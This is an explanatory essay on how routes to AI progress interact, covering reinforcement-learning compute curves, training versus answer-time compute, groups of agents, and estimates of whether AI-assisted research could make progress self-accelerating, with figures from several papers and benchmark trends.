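Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes successful approaches more likely. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied how the results change with the compute used in this stage. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 1,000 maths problems kept out of training.

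They describe the share of correct answers with an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as C grows. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Whether an improvement multiplies with compute depends on which of these it changes. In the example below, the pass rate starts at 0.20, the ceiling is 0.52 and B is 1. The table shows how much more compute the old method would need to match each improvement.

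| Compute as a multiple of M | M halves | B rises to 1.2 | Ceiling rises to 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 1× | 1.8× |
| 2 | 2× | 1.15× | 2.9× |
| 3 | 2× | 1.25× | 8.2× |
| 4 | 2× | 1.32× | No amount is enough |

Halving M saves half the compute at every scale, so this gain multiplies exactly. A steeper curve becomes more valuable as compute grows. A higher ceiling eventually allows pass rates that the old method can't reach however long it runs, so the improvement can no longer be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain.

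The two ceilings in the example come from a real experiment. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Repeated runs of the final recipe varied by about 0.02, so the difference is unlikely to be noise. By contrast, organising the work so that fewer chips sat idle let the model reach about the same ceiling with less compute.

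But an improvement that raises the ceiling in one recipe may not do so in another. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well without the more precise arithmetic. A newer training objective had also raised the ceiling of the original recipe, but going back to the older one within ScaleRL mainly reduced efficiency. The effects of these improvements partly overlapped, so multiplying their separate gains would overstate the total, as it would for the components of the transformer.

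A larger model also seems to make reinforcement learning more productive. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model from Meta, outperformed the smaller model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Scout's estimated performance ceiling was also much higher, which suggests that the smaller model would not catch up even with more compute. The two routes therefore appear to strengthen each other, but two models are too few to show how the benefit grows with scale, especially since they also differ in architecture and earlier training. Khatri and colleagues list a scaling law that includes model size and earlier training compute as future work.

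It is also hard to estimate a ceiling before a model gets close to it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which the pass rate rises by the same amount each time compute doubles, without ever levelling off. On average, both explained more than 99% of the variation in the data used to fit them. A good fit therefore doesn't show that there is a ceiling, let alone that some improvement has raised it. For maths, the predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used in the fit, but they were less reliable for coding and planning.

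Khatri and colleagues' main prediction covered a similar range. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and correctly predicted its result at 100,000. Developers are making much larger jumps. The same paper reports that reinforcement-learning compute grew more than tenfold between OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models. A method that has doubled efficiency so far could still have a lower ceiling, and a test over one doubling of compute might not reveal it.

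Jumps of that size can't continue for long without much larger budgets. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. A tenfold increase would take that to 37.5%, and another to 3.75 times the pre-training compute. Part of the recent growth is therefore a one-off shift of compute into reinforcement learning, and would end even if the gains kept multiplying.

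### Training and computation at answer time

The best-known experiment on this pair comes from Andy Jones's 2021 paper *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*. Jones trained many AlphaZero-style programs to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. He varied how much compute each program used in training and how much it used to search for moves during a game. A program trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

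In Jones's fitted formula, the exchange rate between training and search is the same however much a program searches, so the two gains multiply. People often call this a trade-off, which makes it sound as if training and search weaken each other. More training can replace search only until the program is searching the minimum amount.

Language models might follow the same pattern when they can check their answers. Suppose a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts and a program can identify correct solutions. The model needs 229 attempts for a 90% chance of success. If training raises its success rate to 10%, it needs 22. The training has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in answer-time compute, and the two gains roughly multiply.

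Gains from training and answer-time compute don't multiply if the original success rate is zero. Extra attempts are then useless until training makes the problem at least barely solvable. Training may also have to come first when nobody can check the answers and the model has to choose the one it produces most often. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 50% of the time, extra attempts make it more likely to choose the wrong one. Extra attempts start to help if training raises the frequency of the right answer to 55%.

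For reasoning models, an experiment by Khatri and colleagues comes closest to a test. They ran reinforcement learning with two limits on the length of the model's output, about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens. With the longer limit, the model improved more slowly at first but eventually overtook the other and had a higher estimated ceiling, so the better limit depended on how much training compute they used. This reversal is evidence that output length and training compute interact, whichever scale is used to measure performance.

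That experiment changed the limit during training, which also changed what the model learned, so it doesn't show how much a finished model gains from thinking for longer, or whether that gain is larger for models with more pre-training. To find out, a developer would have to train reasoning models of several sizes with the same reinforcement-learning recipe and test each with several thinking budgets. If the routes multiply, a given increase in pre-training compute would reduce the thinking needed by the same proportion at every level of performance. The Hex result is a reasonable first guess for tasks with a reliable checker, but we have no good estimate for other tasks.

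### Stronger models and groups of agents

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways, one of which is groups of agents. If the gain from working in a group multiplied with the strength of the underlying model, a group would raise the odds of success by the same factor whichever model it used. The gain in percentage points could still be smaller for a stronger model. For example, the factor that raises one model from 35% to 63% would raise a stronger one from 70% to only 88%. There would be better evidence that groups help strong models less if working in a group improved the results of weaker models but worsened those of stronger ones.

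Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report such a reversal. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and organisation, using nine models from three companies. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group, which differed in whether the agents talked to each other and whether one of them coordinated the rest. Groups and single agents had similar computing budgets, so each group had to split its budget among its members.

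| Task set | Single agent succeeds | Best kind of group succeeds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that groups of agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt above that. Five of the six task sets fit this rule, all but the office tasks. But the type of task seems to matter more than the success rate. Agents can study a company's filings, news and operations separately and then combine their findings, whereas each step in the planning tasks depends on the one before. Choosing the best of four kinds of group after the fact also favours groups, and the average change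 across all four kinds was −0.3%.

In the regression behind the 45% threshold, adding agents has a coefficient of 0.040, and its interaction with the single agent's success rate has a coefficient of −0.236. The two effects cancel when the success rate is 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17 on a standardised scale, which corresponds to about 45%. The first coefficient is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the interaction coefficient were exactly right, the threshold could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average success rate to 0.66 above it.

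The interaction is also less certain because it lost statistical significance once Kim and colleagues allowed for the fact that results from the same task set tend to be similar. They then describe it as a directional pattern. The single agent's success rate remained a significant predictor, but that shows only that all systems do better on tasks that one agent already handles well, not that stronger models gain less from working in groups.

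Random errors in the single agent's score will also, by themselves, make the group's gain appear to fall as that score rises. If a single agent gets lucky and scores 50% instead of 45%, its score is 5 points too high and the group's gain over it is 5 points too low. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, avoided this by estimating each model's ability from a different set of tasks.

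The experiment, whose plan was published beforehand, compared groups of AI agents with single agents in customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Another AI model played the customer in about 7,950 conversations. Each group had one agent that planned and spoke to the customer, one that used the database and one that advised on company policy. In the main analysis, groups scored 28 percentage points lower than single agents on average, with a 95% interval of 12 to 44 points lower. Groups also did worse in both cases where the 45% rule predicted a benefit, by 13 and 22 points.

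The result was inconclusive on whether groups help strong models less. Each extra point of ability was associated with a change of −0.41 points in the gain from a group, but the 95% interval ran from −1.51 to +0.68. That interval is consistent with the gain falling steeply, staying the same or growing as ability rises.

The groups may also have done badly because of their design. The planning agent couldn't see the exact format of the database commands, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the planned changes exactly as written, which broke one of the standards Yang and Shi had set in advance. They built a corrected version but didn't run it in the full experiment. In one case, replacing the AI model that played the customer turned a tie into a 10-point advantage for the group. The experiment is good evidence against applying the 45% rule to every group in every setting,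 but weak evidence about what better-organised groups could do.

Both experiments mainly test whether a fixed amount of thinking works better when it is split among several agents. Forecasters who expect large gains from groups are often thinking instead of running many more copies as compute grows. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on how much the groups could write, the groups at best matched a single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens. Kim and colleagues varied the size of groups for two Google models. The weaker model did best with seven agents, while one kind of group using the stronger model did best with fewer. This suggests that adding copies may help strong models less, but the evidence covers only two models and groups of up to nine agents.

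The table lists a verdict for each pair of routes. "Strengthens" means the gain from the first route increases as the second grows, and "weakens" means it decreases.

| Pair | Best evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model size with data | Chinchilla formula | Strengthens; the usual compute trend already includes balanced growth |
| Strict data filtering with compute | Experiments with repeated data | Weakens when good text is scarce |
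| Methods for scarce data with compute | Training on 200 million tokens | Strengthens at small scale; unknown at the frontier |
| Mixture-of-experts with compute | More than 300 models and one larger pair | Strengthens if data and memory also grow |
| More efficient reinforcement learning with compute | Fitted curves | Multiplies if only the midpoint changes |
| A higher reinforcement-learning ceiling with compute | Fitted curves, mostly checked over one doubling | Strengthens, but the ceiling is hard to estimate |
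| Larger models with reinforcement learning | Two models | Probably strengthens; size unknown |
| Training with answer-time compute | Hex; one experiment on output length | Multiplies in Hex; unknown for reasoning models in general |
| Groups of agents with stronger models | 260 combinations and a pre-registered test | Possibly weakens; depends heavily on the task |

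## Testing whether progress on one route speeds up the others

Comparing finished models can show that a better algorithm helps a developer more when they have more compute, but not whether a better model helps researchers find the next algorithm sooner. To find that out, we need to know how much more research people do when their AI improves, and how much further progress the extra research produces.

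Cunningham and colleagues combine these quantities in a single model and ask when acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stop growing. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it for anything from a technology that helps a little with its own improvement to full automation of AI research.

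### How the loops combine

Suppose algorithmic efficiency stands at 100 and researchers add 10 to it in a month, so it grows 10%. Earlier discoveries give researchers more to build on, but they also use up the easiest ideas. If the elasticity of monthly improvement with respect to efficiency is 0.6, researchers will add 10 × 2^0.6, or 15.2, in a month when efficiency stands at 200. That is more than before but only 7.6% of 200, so growth has slowed. For efficiency to keep growing 10% a month, they would have to add 20 that month, which requires an elasticity of 1.

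AI creates a second loop, in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps researchers improve the algorithms. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 2.5%, and a 1% rise in capability raises monthly improvement by 0.2%, then a 1% rise in efficiency raises monthly improvement by 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5%. Because the effects along a loop multiply, the loop stops working if any one of them is zero.

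Neither loop is strong enough alone. But both act on the same algorithms at the same time, so their strengths add up to 1.1.

| Loops at work | Total strength | Monthly improvement when efficiency reaches 200 | Growth rate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past discoveries | 0.6 | 15.2 | 7.6% |
| AI help with research | 0.5 | 14.1 | 7.1% |
| Both | 1.1 | 21.4 | 10.7% |

Acceleration sustains itself when the total exceeds 1, but at 1.1 it is gradual. Efficiency would have to double ten times, or improve about a thousandfold, for the growth rate to double. If the strengths never changed, the formula would give infinite efficiency after about 100 months. Cunningham and colleagues expect the strengths to change, so a total above 1 shows only that progress is accelerating at that point.

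### Where the 15% threshold comes from

To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues add a step between capability and better algorithms. They call it research effort, and it combines human researchers, compute for experiments and AI systems that do research. They then rearrange the condition into a product:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

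The return to research includes the loop from past discoveries. In the example, that loop has a strength of 0.6, leaving a gap of 0.4. The AI loop has a strength of 0.5, and 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, so the combination passes this version of the test too. When algorithms improve at a steady rate, the return equals the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency divided by the logarithmic growth rate of research effort.

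| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3× a year | The 2024 estimate by Ho's earlier team |
| Growth in research effort | 3× a year | Staff at leading developers grew 2–3× a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3× |
| Return to research | 1 | ln 3 / ln 3 |
| Effect of algorithms on capability | 6.5 | ECI points per unit increase in the logarithm of training compute |
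| **Threshold per ECI point** | **0.154, or about 15%** | 1 / (1 × 6.5) |
| Rise in the ECI | 16 points | From Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Rise in research productivity | 4× | A survey of Anthropic engineers |
| **Estimate per ECI point** | **0.087, or about 9%** | ln 4 / 16 |

For the total to reach 1, one more ECI point, the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. The estimated increase is 9%, which gives a total of 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56.

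The survey figure is probably the weakest input. Anthropic's engineers estimated their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think their figure of 4 times is very likely too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per ECI point. Productivity would have had to rise almost 12-fold over the 16 points to reach the threshold.

Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research also needs compute. Researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of developing the models in one study the paper cites. If we use that share as the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour, a fourfold gain in labour multiplies research effort by 4^(1/3), or 1.6. That is about 3% per point, for a total of 0.19.

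Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the same number, using spending. The effect of capability on research effort should equal the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by how much an ECI point is worth compared with running more copies. Older experiments suggest a value of 0.15 to 0.3 for the second factor. Developers would then have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. Nobody outside the companies knows the share, but Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low compared with the shares spent on staff and experiments.

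The return to research is also uncertain. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, instead of 3-fold, the return rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But we can't change that input alone, because a 10-fold improvement in algorithms would account for the whole 15-point annual rise in the ECI and leave none of it to be explained by growth in compute.

A safer approach is to estimate how many of the 15 points come from algorithms. Compute growth of 4.5-fold a year accounts for 9.8 of them, leaving 5.2 for algorithms, which lowers the estimated total strength from 0.56 to 0.41. With research effort growing threefold a year and a 9% gain per point, algorithms would have to account for almost 13 of the 15 points for the total to reach 1. So the negative result is fairly robust to errors in the algorithmic rate, provided the other inputs are roughly right.

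But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the effect has probably been rising. Suppose AI had raised productivity 1.4-fold after the first 8 points and 4-fold after all 16. The gain over the last 8 would then be ln(4 / 1.4) / 8, or 13% per point, close to the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That could mean AI has become much more useful for research. It also means research effort may now be growing more than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research unless algorithms also improved faster.

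### Research productivity and the pace of progress

If each ECI point raises research productivity by 9% and the index rises 15 points a year, the same staff with the same chips would do about 3.6 times (1.09¹⁵) as much research each year as the year before.

This doesn't mean AI would improve 3.6 times as fast. With a return to research of 1, effort has to triple every year just to keep algorithms tripling in efficiency. After two years, researchers put in nine times as much effort, but each tripling also takes nine times as much work, so the pace stays the same.

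We can still use the 3.6 to check whether the estimate is plausible. If AI multiplied research effort by 3.6 a year on top of the 3-fold growth in staff and chips, total effort would grow about 11-fold a year. Algorithms would eventually improve 11-fold a year instead of 3-fold, adding about 8 points to the annual rise in the ECI. If the ECI keeps rising at about 15 points a year, the survey figure is too high, applies only to part of the research, or reflects gains too recent to have affected finished models.

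*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly distinguishes the work an improvement takes from the time it takes. It calls a gain recursive when a system helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Progress can speed up without such a gain if more people work in parallel and share their results. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise weighs AI's contribution to research against the falling productivity of research as capability advances. Faster model releases are therefore weak evidence of feedback unless we also know how much labor and compute went into them.

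### Rival estimates of the return to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, considers a more extreme case than today's, in which AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips and each doubling of efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI researchers.

Suppose the first doubling takes two months. If the second requires three times as much research, twice as many researchers need three months, so progress slows. If it requires only 1.5 times as much, they need a month and a half, and progress speeds up. In general, each doubling takes

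2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before, where r is the return to research. Each doubling takes 35% longer if r is 0.7, and 37% less time if r is 3.

Epoch AI has estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing improvements in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Forethought gives central estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs and 3.5 for SAT solvers. It considers the image recognition estimate the most relevant, but the 90% range for that estimate is 0.8 to 2.4, so it doesn't settle whether r is above 1.

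After allowing for better capabilities and post-training, Eth and Davidson guess that r is currently between 1 and 4. If hardware stops growing, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets out each adjustment behind a later estimate.

| Adjustment | Approximate change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Image-recognition estimate | | 1.4 |
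| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Further gains come from post-training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer reach new scales of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, which kept the target performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Forethought treats the gap as the effect of growing hardware. The other adjustments depend more on judgement.

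Small changes to these guesses can reverse the conclusion. The later report bases its factor of 2 for capability partly on small machine-learning experiments that suggested 1.7. If we use 1.7, assume a factor of 1.2 for post-training and apply the remaining adjustments in proportion, r is 0.84 instead of 1.2. Forethought uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r and puts the chance that progress would initially accelerate at about 60%.

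The figures for research effort are also poor. Counting researchers or papers in one field leaves out ideas from other fields. Transformers, for example, use shortcuts between layers that became popular in image recognition. Counting staff at AI companies leaves out academic research. If the uncounted effort has grown more slowly than the counted effort, the estimates of r are too low. But the models assume that a formula fitted to gradual growth in human research would still apply if AI multiplied research labour a thousandfold, which nobody has tested.

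An r above 1 after full automation is compatible with the 9% estimate, because a loop that is weak today could become strong by then. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much AI contributes while people still do much of the research, whereas Forethought asks what would happen once AI does all of it.

The value of r also doesn't determine how fast AI would improve. If software first doubled after one month and r were 0.7, progress would slow from then on, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first 300 days. If r were 1.2, progress would accelerate only mildly once we allow for less productive parallel work. With Forethought's central estimates, each doubling would take about 3% less time than the one before.

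### Abundant AI labour and scarce compute

AI could make research labour abundant while experiments remain scarce. Researchers often need to train models to find out whether an idea works, so thousands of AI systems with good research ideas might have to wait for the same chips. How much they could achieve depends on how easily more thinking can replace experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a standard formula from economics:

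research effort = (γ × Kˢ + (1 − γ) × Lˢ)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1) / σ

K is compute for experiments, L is research labour from people or AI, and γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is 0, each unit of labour needs a fixed amount of compute, so extra labour is useless without more compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

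In the table, compute for experiments stays fixed while AI increases research labour. Both inputs start at 1, and γ is 0.5.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 1.98× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× |

If σ is 0.5, adding labour can at most double research effort, but if σ is 2, a thousandfold increase in labour raises that effort 266-fold.

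The value of σ also affects whether acceleration can sustain itself. Suppose the loop from past discoveries has a strength of 0.6, and a 1% rise in research effort raises the rate of improvement by 0.6%. If AI can do all the research, the total strength approaches 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 when σ is above 1. When σ is exactly 1, only half of the second term counts, and the total is 0.9. When σ is below 1, the second term eventually disappears, leaving 0.6. The same AI researchers could produce self-sustaining acceleration only in the first case, where the total exceeds 1.

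Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from decisions by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay during those years. If developers can easily replace labour with compute, they should respond by buying much more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu's main regression gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes.

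Their second version counts only near-frontier experiments, because researchers may need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, and those models keep growing. If a developer has ten times as much research compute but its largest models also take ten times as much to train, it can run only the same number of these experiments as before. This version gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that labour and experiments can't replace each other at all.

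Both results come from the same 27 observations. The price of each operation fell, but the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because those experiments got larger. The estimate of σ therefore depends on what researchers need from an experiment, which these data can't show.

The data have other serious problems. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at every company. They acknowledge that this makes the second estimate particularly unreliable, because it implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Their headcounts include staff who don't do research, and they had to estimate many of the wages from job adverts and similar sources. They say their robustness checks gave similar results, but changing how they calculated compute prices lowered the first estimate from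 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the critical value of 1.

Those who expect an explosion have several replies. Forethought argues that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. AI researchers could also find errors before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early and work on methods that need little compute, such as better prompts and tools. Large experiments may not be needed either, since OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

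The first reply fails if researchers need to test ideas near the frontier, because better algorithms also raise the effective compute of the largest models. Small experiments help more, but they may understate the benefit of algorithms whose gains depend on scale. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from models a thousandth of the size multiplies the number of useful experiments by a constant. That eases the bottleneck permanently only if AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolating from small models.

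Surveys suggest that limited compute slows AI progress but doesn't stop it. Researchers interviewed for AI 2027, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, thought that having a tenth of the compute would slow them by 40%. That implies an elasticity of progress with respect to compute of only about 0.22. In another survey, cited by Forethought, five researchers considered AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 copies thinking at 30 times human speed. They expected this 900-fold increase in research labour to make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of 5. Both groups were guessing about situations nobody has experienced, but the second group's answers imply strong diminishing returns to labour.

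Experiments would provide much better evidence. A developer could randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and experimental compute, then measure how much each team improves an algorithm. Whitfill and Wu say they plan to run randomised trials. A similar trial could test the AI loop directly by giving some teams a model 5 ECI points stronger than the other teams' model. At the 15% threshold, the stronger model would have the same effect as multiplying a team's staff and experimental compute by e^(0.154 × 5), or 2.2. At the 9% estimate, the factor would be 1.5.

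Besides compute, the tasks that AI can't do could also limit research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between making AI cheaper to run and making it capable of more research tasks. Its model assumes that doing more of one task can't easily make up for doing less of another. Suppose AI does 80% of the work almost instantly and people concentrate on the remaining 20%. Research can then go at most 5 times as fast, however many copies of the AI a developer runs. If more capable AI reduces the human share to 10%, the limit rises to 10 times. The model leaves out bottlenecks in experimental compute, so the true limit could be lower.

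AI may also improve only some algorithms. If a training process has two stages that each use half the compute, and AI makes one stage ten times as efficient, the process needs 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its original compute, so overall efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. Further work on that stage alone can't raise the overall gain above twofold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the stage that AI hasn't improved limits it. They think the first spurts are most likely in work whose results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster.

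### Limits to working in parallel

More labour may not help much even if compute is plentiful. If each of ten experiments takes a week and depends on the result of the one before, the series takes ten weeks. Running a thousand such series in parallel won't make any of them finish sooner. Extra labour also adds little when two teams make the same discovery.

Most models include a penalty for parallel work. Forethought assumes that labour and compute contribute equally and that doubling the number of researchers raises effective labour by a factor of 2^0.6. Thirty times as many AI researchers then make software progress 30^0.3 = 2.8 times as fast. If each one also thinks 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by a further factor of 30^0.5 = 5.5, because faster thinking doesn't duplicate work the way adding researchers does. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast.

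But under the same formula, this penalty never caps the speed of progress. A million times as many researchers would make progress 63 times as fast, and enough researchers could reach any speed immediately. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an Epoch AI report. He draws an analogy to a robot factory, which couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes however many of today's engineers joined the team.

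In Trammell's model, useful research is limited either by research labour and equipment or by the technology for dividing up work and combining the results, whichever is scarcer. Examples of this technology include software that coordinates teams of agents and faster chips, which shorten steps that have to happen in order. What happens after AI automates research depends on how quickly the capacity for parallel work grows.

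| Growth in capacity for parallel work | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | Acceleration continues as the usual models predict |
| Slower than research effort but faster than the technology being improved | Progress still explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before but doesn't keep accelerating |

An estimate of r above 1 would therefore not be enough to predict an explosion, though in the model an r below 1 would still rule one out if other inputs stayed fixed.

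AI researchers will probably coordinate better than people. Trammell notes that new copies can start with everything the previous ones knew and share code and results without years of training. He expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together, though the number would still be limited. AI could also speed up research without more copies if each copy became more intelligent. Developers could eventually make their AI researchers more varied than a human team, although for now copies tend to share biases.

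Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same amount of time to make NanoGPT training more efficient. We could then see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. Keeping the time fixed helps separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

METR has run a related experiment on the same problem. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human contributors spent about $2,500 worth of labour on each further 1% speed-up. This suggests that spending more on AI agents is not yet a good substitute for human labour on this task. But the agents' progress was measured in a single run, which doesn't show whether they ran out of ways to divide up the work or couldn't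 find harder improvements.

### Revenue and chip production

So far, only algorithmic efficiency could grow inside the loop. Better AI also brings in more money, which developers can spend on chips, data and staff, so growth in compute is partly a result of progress in AI.

Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition to include these loops. In one, better AI raises revenue, which buys more training compute, which makes AI better again. In another, revenue buys more compute for research, which leads to better algorithms. They haven't estimated the loops' strengths, but we can illustrate them using their other figures. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If all of that growth came from a 15-point annual rise in the ECI, each point would raise the log of revenue by ln 3 / 15, or 0.073. Suppose a 1% rise in revenue adds 1% to annual purchases of compute. The training loop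 then has a strength of 0.073 × 6.5 = 0.48. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending, the research loop has a strength of 0.48 × 2/3 = 0.32.

| Channel | If better AI causes all revenue growth | If it causes half |
|---|---|---|
| AI help with research, at 9% per point | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Revenue spent on training compute | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Revenue spent on research compute | 0.32 | 0.16 |
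| Total | 1.36 | 0.96 |

These totals are illustrative, but they show how a wider loop could pass the threshold even when AI help with research alone falls well short. They also depend heavily on the survey of Anthropic engineers. If we use 3% per point instead of 9%, the totals fall to 0.98 and 0.59. Some revenue growth also comes from customers gradually adopting existing tools, and that growth would end even if AI kept improving. Developers fund most of their spending with outside investment, so spending can grow faster than revenue for a while and then fall abruptly if investors lose confidence.

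Chip research adds another loop. AI that helps design better chips gives developers more compute for the same money, which helps them build better AI. Forethought reports that the cost of computing has historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. It warns that both figures may be too high. Both figures are well above most estimates for software, but this loop works more slowly because manufacturers have to build factories and produce the chips.

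*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback between different fields of research with the effect of a growing economy. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors made growth infinite within six years. The simulation shows that a small amount of automation elsewhere can matter a great deal once AI does all software research, but it assumes that full automation has already happened, and today's evidence leaves that step the most uncertain. The paper also finds that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

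The wider loop depends on construction, electricity and public consent as well as research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

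## Looking for acceleration in the overall capability trend

If gains on one route were already speeding up the others substantially, AI capability would rise faster every year. Anyone can check this using published benchmark scores, without internal data from AI companies. But spending, release dates and the choice of benchmarks can also affect the trend in those scores.

### Before and after 2024

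According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Epoch AI advises caution about scores from before 2023. Ho and colleagues also found a break in the trend in April 2024. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models. The best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. The best non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025.

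The faster rate has hardly changed since. GPT-5 splits the period roughly in half.

| From | To | Rise in the ECI | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 13.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 12.5 | 14.9 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 in September 2026, as Epoch AI reports. The trend line gives 165.3 for the start of that month, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8.

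Comparisons between single models like this depend heavily on which models we choose. If we start with o1, released only three months after o1-mini, the first rate falls to 11.5 points a year and progress seems to have sped up by 30%. Epoch AI bases its line on all 13 reasoning models that set a record, and describes their advance as linear.

METR's time horizon also grew faster after 2023, though the doubling time depends on the period and on the tasks.

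| Period | Task set | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2024 | Larger set, January 2026 | About 7.6 months |
| Since 2023 | Original set | 165 days, or 5.4 months |
| Since 2023 | Larger set, January 2026 | 131 days, or 4.3 months |
| Since 2024 | Larger set, January 2026 | About 3.6 months |

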